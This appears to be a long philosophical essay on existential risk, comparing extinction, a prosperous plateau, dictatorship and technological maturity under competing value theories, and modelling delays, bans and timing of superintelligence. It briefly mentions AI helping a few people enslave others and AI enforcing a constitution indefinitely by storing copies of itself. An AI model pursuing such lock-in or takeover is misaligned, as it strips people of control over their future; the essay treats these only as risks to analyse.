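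This last argument can't apply to every change. Vaccines and anaesthetics removed old limits, and people still found plenty to want. The argument is more convincing for beings who could rewrite all their desires at will, but a civilization could have mature technology without living like that. Fukuyama's worry is more concrete, since enhancing only a few people might be enough to bring about what he fears. But a society could respond by offering enhancements to everyone or by protecting the rights of those who declined them.

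Bostrom is mainly concerned with losing the option of enhancement, whereas his critics fear the results of using it. A mature civilization whose people chose not to enhance themselves might satisfy both sides for a time. The critics could reply that such restraint wouldn't last, because once some parents enhanced their children, others would feel they had to do the same. The plateau also may not rule out a transformation, since changing human genes may require much less than maturity. Bostrom's argument therefore counts more clearly against a permanent ban on enhancement than against the plateau.

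Neither side has shown that the loss it fears would be comparable to extinction. Staying as we are would be a loss on that scale only if transformed lives would be many times better than ordinary good ones. And if our descendants were transformed but still raised children, made jokes and grieved for their friends, they would have kept much of what we value in being human.

The philosopher Martin Heidegger feared the loss of humanity's essential nature so much that he showed little interest in the danger of extinction. He even described mechanized agriculture as essentially the same as the extermination camps. Hecker suggests he meant that both came from the same way of seeing the world, not that they were equally wrong. But Hecker points out that extinction would end any chance of recovering a more meaningful way of life. So even someone who shares Heidegger's fear has reason to think extinction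 worse than a transformation that people might one day reverse.

### Control over nature as a measure

These disagreements raise a doubt about whether technological maturity is a neutral standard. Bostrom treats it as purely descriptive, but Hecker argues that its apparent neutrality rests on a familiar view of technology as a tool that people can use well or badly. That view already favours technology. On that view, greater capability and efficiency are good unless something goes wrong, and then the designers or users are to blame. If we judge a future by how close it comes to the maximum feasible control, more control looks like progress before anyone has said what the control is for.

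Some good things also seem to depend on a lack of control. A friendship would change if you could adjust your friend's affection for you, even if you promised never to do it. A forest that survives only because a civilization spared it might be less wild than one that nobody could have cleared. Since maturity requires only that technologies are available, a civilization could lose these goods without using any of the technologies.

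Bostrom can reply that his definition doesn't imply that control is good, and that control over nature is useful for many aims, including protecting forests and helping animals. The objection therefore weakens the inference that a future with less control has less value, but it doesn't refute the definition. Whether someone accepts that inference depends on how much they value things that control would spoil.

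In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that any definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. They propose studying extinction and global catastrophes separately from "existential ethics", which asks what is good or bad about different forms of society. This would let people who disagree about enhancement work together on preventing pandemics. But the permanent dictatorship would belong mainly to existential ethics, and we would still have to decide how bad it is. Bostrom accepts that his concept is partly evaluative and compares it to "democracy". We can tell without any moral theory that a jar of pebbles isn't a democracy, but harder cases may require a value judgment.

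### Verdicts on the five futures

The table assumes that the mature civilization is free and the plateau is reasonably just. "Wellbeing" means linear value.

| What matters | Early extinction | Prosperous plateau | Subsistence collapse | Permanent dictatorship | Mature civilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | Total loss | Almost total loss | Almost total loss | Almost total loss | No loss |
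| Freedom and political life | Total loss | No loss | Uncertain | Almost total loss | No loss |
| Justice | Total loss, or none if only injustice counts | Little or no loss | Uncertain | Very large loss | Little or no loss |
| Answers to scientific questions | Total loss | Partial loss | Very large loss | Depends on the rulers | Little or no loss |
| Art and achievement | Total loss | Little loss for each person | Large loss | Large loss if people can't create freely | Little loss |
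| Help for wild animals | Total loss | Large or total loss | Total loss | Depends on the rulers | No loss if people choose to help |
| Untouched nature | Possible gain | Some loss | Little loss | Depends on the rulers | Possibly a large loss |
| Human nature as it is | Total loss | Little or no loss | No loss | Possibly a large loss | Possibly a large loss |
| The option to transform it | Total loss | Uncertain | Total loss | Total loss for the subjects | No loss |

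To see which verdicts depend on large numbers, suppose that nobody can ever leave Earth or emulate a mind, and that humanity has at most ten thousand years left. The mature civilization then has about a billion people, the same as the plateau. Early extinction is still terrible, and the subsistence collapse still loses more than 99% of the possible years of life, along with most of science. The dictatorship is as bad for each subject as before, and it is still an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold if an unfree life is worth less than half as much as a free one.

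The verdict on the plateau changes most. Its people no longer miss out on vast numbers of additional lives, so the remaining losses are some scientific answers, perhaps the option to transform human nature, and the chance to help wild animals. The first two losses seem unlikely to reach even the 50% threshold. The third could reach it more easily, because there would still be a thousand wild vertebrates for every person. But if people on the plateau could learn to relieve most of these animals' suffering with vaccines and contraceptives, they wouldn't need mature technology for this either.

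## Deciding when moral theories disagree

Someone who is certain that value is linear can easily judge the prosperous plateau, and so can someone who is certain that only freedom and justice matter, though they reach opposite verdicts. Most people are less certain, so they need a way to judge the plateau without first settling which values are correct.

Bostrom thinks we clearly should allow for the possibility that we are wrong about what is good, although he calls how best to do so "an open question". He gives the example of an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other important effects. The event is bad if biodiversity matters for its own sake and neutral otherwise. Since it can't be good, we have a reason to prevent it even if we are unsure. The plateau is harder to judge this way because giving up maturity would be a disaster on the total view but a benefit on some suffering-focused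 views.

### Keeping options open

Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers to grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might pick a future that seemed best but was in fact badly flawed. He concludes that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, preserving our ability to recognize what is good and steer toward it has great option value. Option value is the worth of keeping choices open while we don't know which outcome is best.

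He therefore wants humanity to reach a state in which people have much greater intelligence and knowledge, sounder judgment, far more technology and resources, and a much better ability to solve global problems together. He also wants their values to remain uncorrupted, or even improve, along the way. Coordination and technology give people more options, better judgment helps them foresee where each option leads, and good values make them more likely to want the right one.

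Nothing in this argument mentions 10³⁴ years of life, so it might support maturity even for people who reject astronomical value. To test this, let extinction be worth 0 and the plateau 1. Suppose there is a chance p that a mature future would be better than the plateau, in which case it is worth m, and suppose people will find out whether it is better before they have to choose. If it is better, they go on to maturity. Otherwise, they stay where they are. Keeping the option open is then worth

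p × m + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 + p(m − 1).

Making the plateau permanent leaves a value of 1 and loses p(m − 1). The loss is half of the total when p(m − 1) is 1, and 90% when p(m − 1) is 9. If there is an even chance that maturity is better, maturity would have to be three times as good as the plateau for the loss to reach 50%, and 19 times as good for the loss to reach 90%. If the chance is 10%, maturity would have to be 11 times as good and 91 times as good, respectively.

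These numbers are small compared with 10¹⁶, so the option-value argument needs large stakes but not astronomical ones. Someone who thinks a mature future would be at most twice as good as the plateau would lose at most half the expected value by giving up that future, however likely they think it is to be better.

The calculation also assumes that people choose correctly. Suppose maturity is equally likely to be worth 2 or −10, a plateau is worth 1, and people judge correctly nine times in ten. If maturity is good, they can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. If it is bad, they can expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. The average is 0.9, so they would be better off on a guaranteed plateau. If they judged correctly 95% of the time, the average would be 1.2 and the option would be worth keeping.

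Only one of Bostrom's four features is technological, and having that feature without the other three may be worse than not having it. The permanent dictatorship has the technology, and its rulers can coordinate. But its subjects can't act on what they learn about how to live, and its rulers may not want to learn.

A plateau that people can leave keeps almost every option open. They could spend ten thousand years improving their institutions and their understanding of ethics, then decide whether to go further. Bostrom has little reason to object to this delay, since he considers even several million years brief, and by his definition such a society isn't permanently stagnant. The options remain open only as long as people survive and can still leave the plateau. If the risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000 per century, a pause of ten thousand years has a 1% chance of ending in extinction, and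 a pause of a million years has a 63% chance.

People on a permanent technological plateau would have a billion years for moral philosophy and might discover exactly what a good future would contain, but they could not create it if it required technology they could never build, such as starships. A mature civilization would have most of the plateau's options and many more, because it could choose to live as people do on the plateau. But it could not undo every change. People who have rewritten their own desires may no longer be able to want their old lives back, and once people have gained the power to clear a forest, nobody can return it to the time before they had that power.

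In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a similar order of events: humanity first makes itself safe and then holds a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. *Democratising Risk*, the critique by Cremer and Kemp, objects that we can't identify threats to our potential before we know what that potential is. Nobody wants to preserve every option, since some are dystopias. Becoming safe also requires choosing between values, because people who hope to overcome human biology see danger in slowing technology down, while others see it in speeding technology up.

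Cremer and Kemp consider the reasonable reply that almost nobody wants to live in some futures, such as a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike might remove many plausibly good options. This reply covers early extinction and probably the permanent dictatorship, but not the plateau. To say how much option value the plateau destroys, we have to judge how good the lost options might have been, and people who disagree about population ethics will give very different answers.

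### Averaging over moral theories

A more precise approach is to treat moral theories as we treat possible outcomes. We weight each theory's valuation by our credence in the theory, meaning how likely we think it is to be true, and then take the average across theories.

Suppose we have 1% credence in linear value and 99% credence in the bounded theory with k = 10¹⁷, on which the plateau is almost perfect. Humanity will certainly reach a mature future with 10³⁴ years of good life unless it settles on the plateau, which has 10¹⁸. If we scale both theories so that extinction is worth 0 and the mature future 1, the plateau is worth 10⁻¹⁶ on the linear theory and 0.99995 on the bounded one. By settling on the plateau, we lose

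0.01 × (1 − 10⁻¹⁶) + 0.99 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1% of the expected value.

Now measure both theories in years of good life. For the bounded theory, this means multiplying its values by k, so that when few people have lived, an extra year counts for about one year on either theory. The ceiling is then 10¹⁷ years. The expected value with maturity is

0.01 × 10³⁴ + 0.99 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 10³²,

and on the plateau it is

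0.01 × 10¹⁸ + 0.99 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁷.

The plateau keeps about one part in 10¹⁵ of the expected value, so settling on it is an almost total loss.

Both calculations use the same credences and, within each theory, the same comparison of the futures. They differ only in the exchange rate between the theories. Let s be the difference in value between extinction and maturity on the linear theory, divided by the same difference on the bounded theory. The share we lose is then approximately 0.01s/(0.01s + 0.99).

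| How much larger the gap is on the linear theory (s) | Share of expected value lost on the plateau |
|---|---|
| 1 (equal ranges) | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 891 | 90% |
| 10¹⁷ (years of life) | Almost 100% |

Neither theory determines s. On linear value, a second billion years on Earth is worth as much as the first, and on the bounded theory it is worth far less. These comparisons are each made within one theory, so we can't use them to work out whether a unit of value on one theory is worth a unit on the other. Similarly, two teachers who mark on different scales might each rank their own students perfectly, but we couldn't use their marks to compare the classes.

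One can defend equal ranges by comparing moral theories to voters. Just as voters don't get extra votes for caring more, a theory isn't more likely to be true because more would be at stake if it were. Equal ranges also avoid a new kind of fanaticism. If we measure in years of life, a credence of one in 10¹⁷ in linear value is enough to make the plateau a 50% loss, so people who were practically certain that the theory was false would still have to follow it. With equal ranges, it would take a credence of about 50% to make the plateau that large a loss.

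But giving theories equal ranges makes the value of a life depend on what else is possible. Suppose physicists discover that a mature civilization could have 10⁵⁴ years of life instead of 10³⁴. To keep the best future at 1, the linear theory must then divide the value of a year of life today by 10²⁰. The theory would have far less influence on decisions about people alive today, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much a year of life matters.

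One reason to measure in years of life is that the two theories seem to agree about small numbers. Someone who believes in a ceiling can care about a neighbour's happiness exactly as much as someone who doesn't, and they disagree only about what extra lives are worth once enormously many people have lived. If we hold fixed what they agree about, the linear theory has much more at stake. However, we could equally well suppose that they agree about how good the best future would be and disagree about how close the plateau comes to it, which takes us back to equal ranges. Both descriptions fit the theories, and there seems to be no neutral way to choose between them.

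Cremer and Kemp point out that methods of this kind tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh other views once we assume large future populations. They also ask whether moral theories are comparable at all, whether moral uncertainty is like uncertainty about facts, and how a group could apply such a method. At least in this example, total utilitarianism does outweigh the other views when the theories are compared in years of life, but not when they are given equal ranges.

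Measuring value in years of life doesn't necessarily favour maturity either. Suppose we also have some credence in a suffering-focused theory on which the mature future is as bad as it is good on the linear theory. If that credence is 0.9%, the mature future is still worth about 10³¹ years of good life in expectation, and settling on the plateau loses almost all of that value. If it is 1.1%, the mature future is worth about −10³¹ years, and settling on the plateau avoids an outcome far worse than extinction. The verdict would then depend on which of the two theories we find slightly more likely, even though we think both are almost certainly false.

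With equal ranges, our doubts about the ceiling matter much more than our small credence in linear value. Suppose we divide the 99% evenly between k = 10¹⁷, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹. The plateau loses almost nothing on the first, 37% on the second and 90% on the third. Averaging these with the linear theory gives a loss of 43%, of which linear value contributes one percentage point. This loss is close to Greaves's lower threshold of 50%, and no theory dominates the rest.

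If we follow the theory we think most likely, our choice depends on how we count theories, although we avoid having to compare them. Someone with 30% credence in linear value and 70% in some ceiling would follow a bounded theory. If they divided the 70% equally among four possible ceilings, each would have 17.5%, and linear value would become the most likely theory, even though their beliefs had not changed.

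Early extinction loses all value on both of the original theories, and the subsistence collapse loses at least 95% on both, so neither is acceptable at any exchange rate between the theories. We need to choose an exchange rate only for futures like the plateau, which are nearly perfect on one theory and nearly worthless on another.

### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp think a few people have already made this choice on everyone's behalf. In *Democratising Risk*, they describe a "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. They trace it to Bostrom's early papers and find it in most of the field's best-known books. The approach has three pillars: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism turns the total view into a duty to create as much wellbeing as possible. Strong longtermism holds that, in at least some situations, we should choose whatever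 has the best expected effect on the far future. Together, the three pillars imply an overwhelming duty to secure the enormous value a technologically mature future could have.

Cremer and Kemp object that this approach puts a future in which a nuclear war soon kills everyone in the same category as one in which people live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. They expect that many people would find it unintuitive to treat the two as morally equivalent. The second future is almost exactly the prosperous plateau.

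Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people accept the pillars. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine what is right, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of these. A 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they argue that researchers who advise governments about everyone's future shouldn't rely on a single unrepresentative view that might be wrong.

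Bostrom's 2013 paper offers part of a reply. He describes the classes of existential catastrophe as "of comparable seriousness", which doesn't mean equally bad, and he allows that how bad they are may vary a great deal between moral theories. Cremer and Kemp also exaggerate when they suggest that, on this approach, anything short of exploiting all available matter is a failure. Bostrom requires only that mature technology be available, and he counts it as a success if humanity realizes a reasonably large part of its potential. A defender could add that a single category often contains things of very different seriousness, just as murder and car theft can both be felonies.

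This reply would be better if nothing depended on the category, but Bostrom's maxipok rule depends on it. Under maxipok, we should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose one policy gives a 60% chance of a good mature future and a 40% chance of the plateau, while another gives a 61% chance of that same future and a 39% chance of extinction. The second policy is better under maxipok, because the plateau and extinction both count equally as not OK. With linear value, this is the right choice. On the bounded theory with k = 10¹⁷, the first policy secures nearly 100% of the possible value and the second only 61%. Bostrom presents maxipok as a rule of thumb rather than an absolute principle, and anyone who takes the bounded theory seriously shouldn't follow it in this case. Cremer and Kemp's objection therefore matters in practice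 even if nobody believes that the two futures are equally bad.

Cremer and Kemp's own proposal is to let a much wider range of people decide which risks are worth taking, through surveys, a more diverse field and citizens' assemblies. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, according to which a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. This is a good reason to consult widely about whether a technology is dangerous. It is less clear that wide consultation helps with the value of additional lives, because people can't check their answers to that question and may not agree that it has a correct one. The argument from fairness, that people who would bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it, seems more convincing here.

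Bostrom doesn't oppose public deliberation. He expects that most of the world's population would come to favour reducing existential risk if they thought about it carefully, even if nobody represented future people. This is plausible for extinction, but whether they would agree about a permanent plateau short of technological maturity is partly a question for psychologists.

### What people think about the end of humanity

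Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction about his three outcomes. They asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and everyone dying. Those who chose the second difference considered extinction uniquely bad.

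Other participants received different versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future that was better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. For each group, the table gives the percentage of those with the expected ranking who considered extinction uniquely bad.

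| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The study surveyed 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States, 196 students and 71 people whose top cause was existential risk. All the differences from the original question were statistically significant in the British, US and student samples, except for sterilization in the United States. The researchers conclude that people ordinarily focus on the victims and neglect what comes later. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to consider extinction uniquely bad.

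People's first reactions differ from Parfit's view, but most agree with him once they picture a long and wonderful future. This gives defenders of the techno-utopian approach some encouragement, because people might accept a view after careful thought even if it is unpopular now.

The results don't support the view that the plateau is a catastrophe, though. The utopia version describes a long, peaceful and happy future, but doesn't mention other planets, emulated minds or an enormous population. A particularly happy plateau could fit most of this description, so someone may consider extinction uniquely bad because it would prevent something like the plateau. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint, whereas the linear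 case against the plateau depends on a confident yes.

The large effects of wording also limit what we can learn from any single poll. The Future of Life Institute's article on the experiments, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), concludes that laypeople's views on extinction "may be relatively unstable", perhaps partly because the questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. This instability is a reason to prefer citizens' assemblies to quick surveys, but it also means that whoever writes an assembly's briefing materials could greatly influence its verdict.

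People's priorities may be harder to change than their judgments of badness. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% of participants said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. The median American put its probability at 5%, but thought the probability would have to be 30% before preventing extinction should be society's very highest priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%. When Americans ranked eight social issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

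The researchers then tried to change these priorities. They asked some participants to consider a risk to a city of a million people before considering extinction, which lowered the median probability of extinction that participants required before making it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%. Yet these participants gave extinction no more priority over other issues than anyone else did. Spending 10–15 minutes teaching people to calculate expected values didn't change their priorities either. People may already reason roughly this way, or they may not base their priorities on such calculations at all. In either case, a government probably couldn't win public support for avoiding the plateau just by explaining the arithmetic of 10³⁴ years of life.

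The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were that extinction would destroy all human progress, break our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to those who died. On the plateau, however, people keep the progress they have made, future generations are born and cared for, and nobody dies in a catastrophe.

Another study suggests that people care about how long humanity lasts, not only how many people ever live. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked people to compare a population of 1 million that lasts for 300,000 years with a population of 1 billion that lasts for 300 years. People preferred the longer history, even though the total number of people and the total happiness were the same, which makes the two equally good on the total view. Such a preference makes a billion years on the plateau look very attractive,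 but it could also count in favour of a mature civilization that lasted for a trillion years.

None of these experiments asked about permanent stagnation. A direct test could adapt Parfit's question again by asking people to compare three outcomes: a civilization spread across the stars, a billion good years on Earth, and extinction this century. On linear value, the difference between the first two is about 10¹⁶ times as great as the difference between the last two. Cremer and Kemp would presumably expect most people to say that the difference between the last two is greater. The question would be worth asking twice, first without any explanation and then after people had heard the best arguments on both sides.

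## Judging delays, bans and controls on technology

Governments influence whether civilization plateaus or reaches technological maturity only indirectly, by delaying technologies, banning them or controlling how people use them. Each of these policies may change how likely humanity is to reach maturity, to die out first, or to end up somewhere worse.

### The cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how much humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. Stars are already giving off energy that nobody can recover later. He considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, because we can be less sure that aliens won't settle parts of a larger region first. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could power 10²⁵ emulated minds, every century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ fewer per second.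 With ten billion biological people around each star instead, the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

These numbers seem to make speed enormously important, but Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care far more about safety. To see why, suppose the resources will last a billion years and produce the same value in every year of use. A delay of d years then loses d/10⁹ of the value. If the delay also raises the chance of success from P to P + g, it is worthwhile as long as

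(P + g) × (1 − d/10⁹) > P.

A delay that raises the chance of success from 99% to 100% is worthwhile if it lasts no more than 10 million years. If it raises the chance from 50% to 51%, the limit is about 20 million years. Bostrom's own figure for a gain of one percentage point is "over 10 million years". A 50-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by 5 in 100 million.

This comparison depends on the resources lasting far longer than any delay we are likely to cause, not on the number of lives lost per second. If the supercluster had a millionth as many stars, delay and failure would each lose a millionth as many lives. But someone who valued the future 1% less for every year it was postponed would accept a delay of only a year or two for the same percentage point of safety.

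A pause of ten thousand years would waste only 0.001% of the resources, but natural risks alone would create roughly a 1% chance of extinction in that time. Nearly all the expected loss from a long pause therefore comes from what might go wrong during it.

Bostrom gives different advice to people who hold a person-affecting view. He thinks that, on this view, extinction would be a very large disaster but roughly comparable to poverty and disease if nobody alive today could live long enough to benefit from space settlement. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people alive today will live that long below about 1%, and this chance gives those who hold the view a reason to hurry.

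### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to AI that far surpasses human abilities. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching it immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when

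(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

Waiting may be better still, since researchers could use the time to make the system safer. But in the model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, about 2.5% of today's people die during each year of waiting. Suppose a launch now has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes two percentage points of risk. Of the 2.5% who die meanwhile, four fifths would have survived a launch now, so about 2% of people lose their chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

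| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only if the risk is high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly falls at all, there is usually little point in waiting.

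In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest just after a sufficiently powerful system exists, because researchers can then test that system. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best policy is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for a few months to a few years before deploying it fully.

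The broad pattern is fairly stable, but some individual results change with the assumptions. In the basic model, if the risk is 50% and never falls, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people also care 3% less about each year than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after launch is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

Both papers compare the danger of acting with what is lost by waiting. People now alive would lose 2.5% of what they could gain if technology were delayed by a year, so for them, reducing a low risk by one percentage point is worth a wait of about five months. The 2003 paper counts the whole future, which loses only about a billionth of its value from the same delay, so the same reduction is worth a wait of more than ten million years. A pause of a century is therefore practically a permanent ban for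 people alive today, but on the total view it loses one part in ten million of the future's value.

Binder (2021) warns in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading AI safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Presumably, a technique that made deploying AGI somewhat safer could persuade these actors to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited.

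### Objections to the 2026 model

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts people's wellbeing but mostly ignores their preferences, including the wish for humanity to continue. He doubts that many people would accept a substantial chance of everyone dying in return for a thousand years of life. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He accuses Bostrom of leaving himself room to disown the advice if anyone challenges it.

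When readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar concerns on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it means that the results aren't advice about what to do overall.

Even a little concern for later generations changes those results considerably. One reader modified the model for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the earlier example, where the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, these people would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 6% rather than 19%.

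Other readers pointed out that AI could do worse than kill everyone, for instance by helping a few powerful people enslave the rest forever. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after success would be good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would fall from 97% to 49%. The simple model also measures only average life expectancy, which would rise from 40 years to 42 if a launch killed 97% of people and gave the others 1,400 years each. Bostrom's later calculations do take into account who gains and who loses, and he argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old or ill can't wait for a later one.

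Several readers also complained that Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of living longer. He agrees that better medicine would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. For example, he says that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years.

### A permanent ban on advanced AI

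Suppose fear of AI led humanity to give up developing it forever. One argument for calling this an existential catastrophe assumes that settling other stars is practically impossible without advanced AI. People might live on Earth much as they do now for another 100,000 years, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them. On this argument, they would realize perhaps a billionth of the possible value, so the ban would be almost as bad as extinction. They would also go without the wealth and medical treatments that AI could have provided.

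These claims don't all depend on the same values.

| Claim | What someone must care about for it to count heavily |
|---|---|
| Nobody can settle other stars without advanced AI | Astronomical value |
| A future without AI realizes a billionth of what is possible | Astronomical value |
| Without AI, a natural disaster kills everyone after 100,000 years | Humanity's survival on Earth |
| AI would cure diseases and end poverty | The welfare of people now or later |

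A disaster after 100,000 years would matter even to someone who wants only a billion good years on Earth. But an average survival of 100,000 years implies a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, ten times Ord's estimate of natural risk. Anyone arguing that a ban on AI would shorten humanity's future would also need to show that AI, even counting its own dangers, would make people safer than other protective technology could.

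A permanent ban can also look extremely bad because of its effect on people now alive. On Bostrom's assumptions, launching superintelligence now with a chance s of success gives them an expected 1,400 × s years of life, whereas a ban leaves them with 40. The ban loses more than 50% of what they would lose through extinction if s is above 6%, and more than 90% if s is above 29%. So even if we count only people who already exist and no one settles space, the ban could reach either of Greaves's thresholds. But this depends on centuries of extra life that only AI can provide. If AI would add just 20 years, the ban would lose no more than a third of what extinction would.

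On the total view, it matters whether a ban on AI prevents technological maturity. If people could reach maturity without advanced AI but needed an extra ten thousand years, the ban would only delay it.

### Bans that can end and bans that can't

A ban with no end date may not be permanent. Suppose that in every century there is a 1% chance that people will lift it and a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will go extinct. The ban will then last about ten thousand years on average, but there is a 99% chance that people will eventually lift it. If the chance of lifting it is one in a million per century, there is a 99% chance that extinction will come first, even if the ban is officially temporary.

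Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent by accident. Just as a swimmer who dreads cold water may keep deciding to go in a minute later, a government might agree that it should deploy a technology eventually but postpone it whenever the date arrives. This could happen even if no individual changed their mind. If the people in charge were always healthy and had decades left to live, each new group might prefer to wait, although their predecessors had expected them to go ahead.

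He thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent when the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer. A tightly enforced international ban leaves nowhere for development to continue, and its enforcement system might become totalitarian. But a weaker ban could drive development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. Competition reduces the risk of a permanent pause, but it also makes a pause harder to maintain while people still need it.

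One way to reduce this problem is to make an agreement expire unless governments renew it. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends reauthorization clauses for major international treaties, especially those on space resources and the rights of digital beings. A ban on AI could have one too. The paper also suggests slowing AI development to give people more time to deliberate before any values or institutions become permanent. A pause can prevent that kind of lock-in, but the pause itself could become permanent.

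### Maxipok and the strong world government

Bostrom's maxipok rule favours whatever makes existential catastrophe least likely. This is good advice if likely futures fall into two groups, one with high value and one with value near zero, and nothing we do can create a future well outside both. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it holds, we can improve our prospects only by making the good group more likely. Bostrom has written that the concept of existential risk is less useful if there is a wide range of roughly equally plausible futures between very good and very bad.

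The paper tests maxipok with a case called Strong World Government, in which new biological weapons would allow a small terrorist group to kill everyone on Earth. A powerful world government would reduce the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1% to 0%. But it would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times.

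Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b stands for doing nothing, and x for creating the government. The change in expected value is

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

The first part is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second is the trajectory impact, which comes from making the future better or worse if no catastrophe happens. If the future without the government is worth 1 as long as people survive, then

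existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01,

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05,

total = −0.04.

Maxipok recommends creating the government because it reduces existential risk, yet humanity would be better off without it.

But the same world government would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5%. How long the danger lasts also matters. If the 1% risk returned every century for six centuries, humanity would have a 94% chance of surviving without the government. If nearly all the value came after those centuries, the government's guaranteed 95% of the value would be slightly better. If value has a low ceiling, losing 5% of future wellbeing might also reduce total value very little.

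Much also depends on whether the government's restrictions are permanent. If they made life 5% worse for ten thousand years and then people restored their freedoms, the loss over a billion years would be 0.00005%. Some defenders of maxipok argue more generally that the effects of everything except existential catastrophe eventually fade. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by storing copies of itself and checking later versions against them. Groups that settled different star systems might also be able to defend their territory forever. The paper considers some form of lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

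### Maturity or survival as the only target

A government that judged policies only by whether humanity survived or reached technological maturity could make a much worse mistake. Suppose it can choose among three policies, and humanity reaches maturity whenever it survives.

| Policy | Chance of survival and maturity | Value of the surviving future | Chance of avoiding existential catastrophe | Expected value |
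|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light regulation | 90% | 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Strong world government | 94% | 0.9 | 94% | 0.85 |
| Permanent dictatorship | 98% | 0.4 | 0% | 0.39 |

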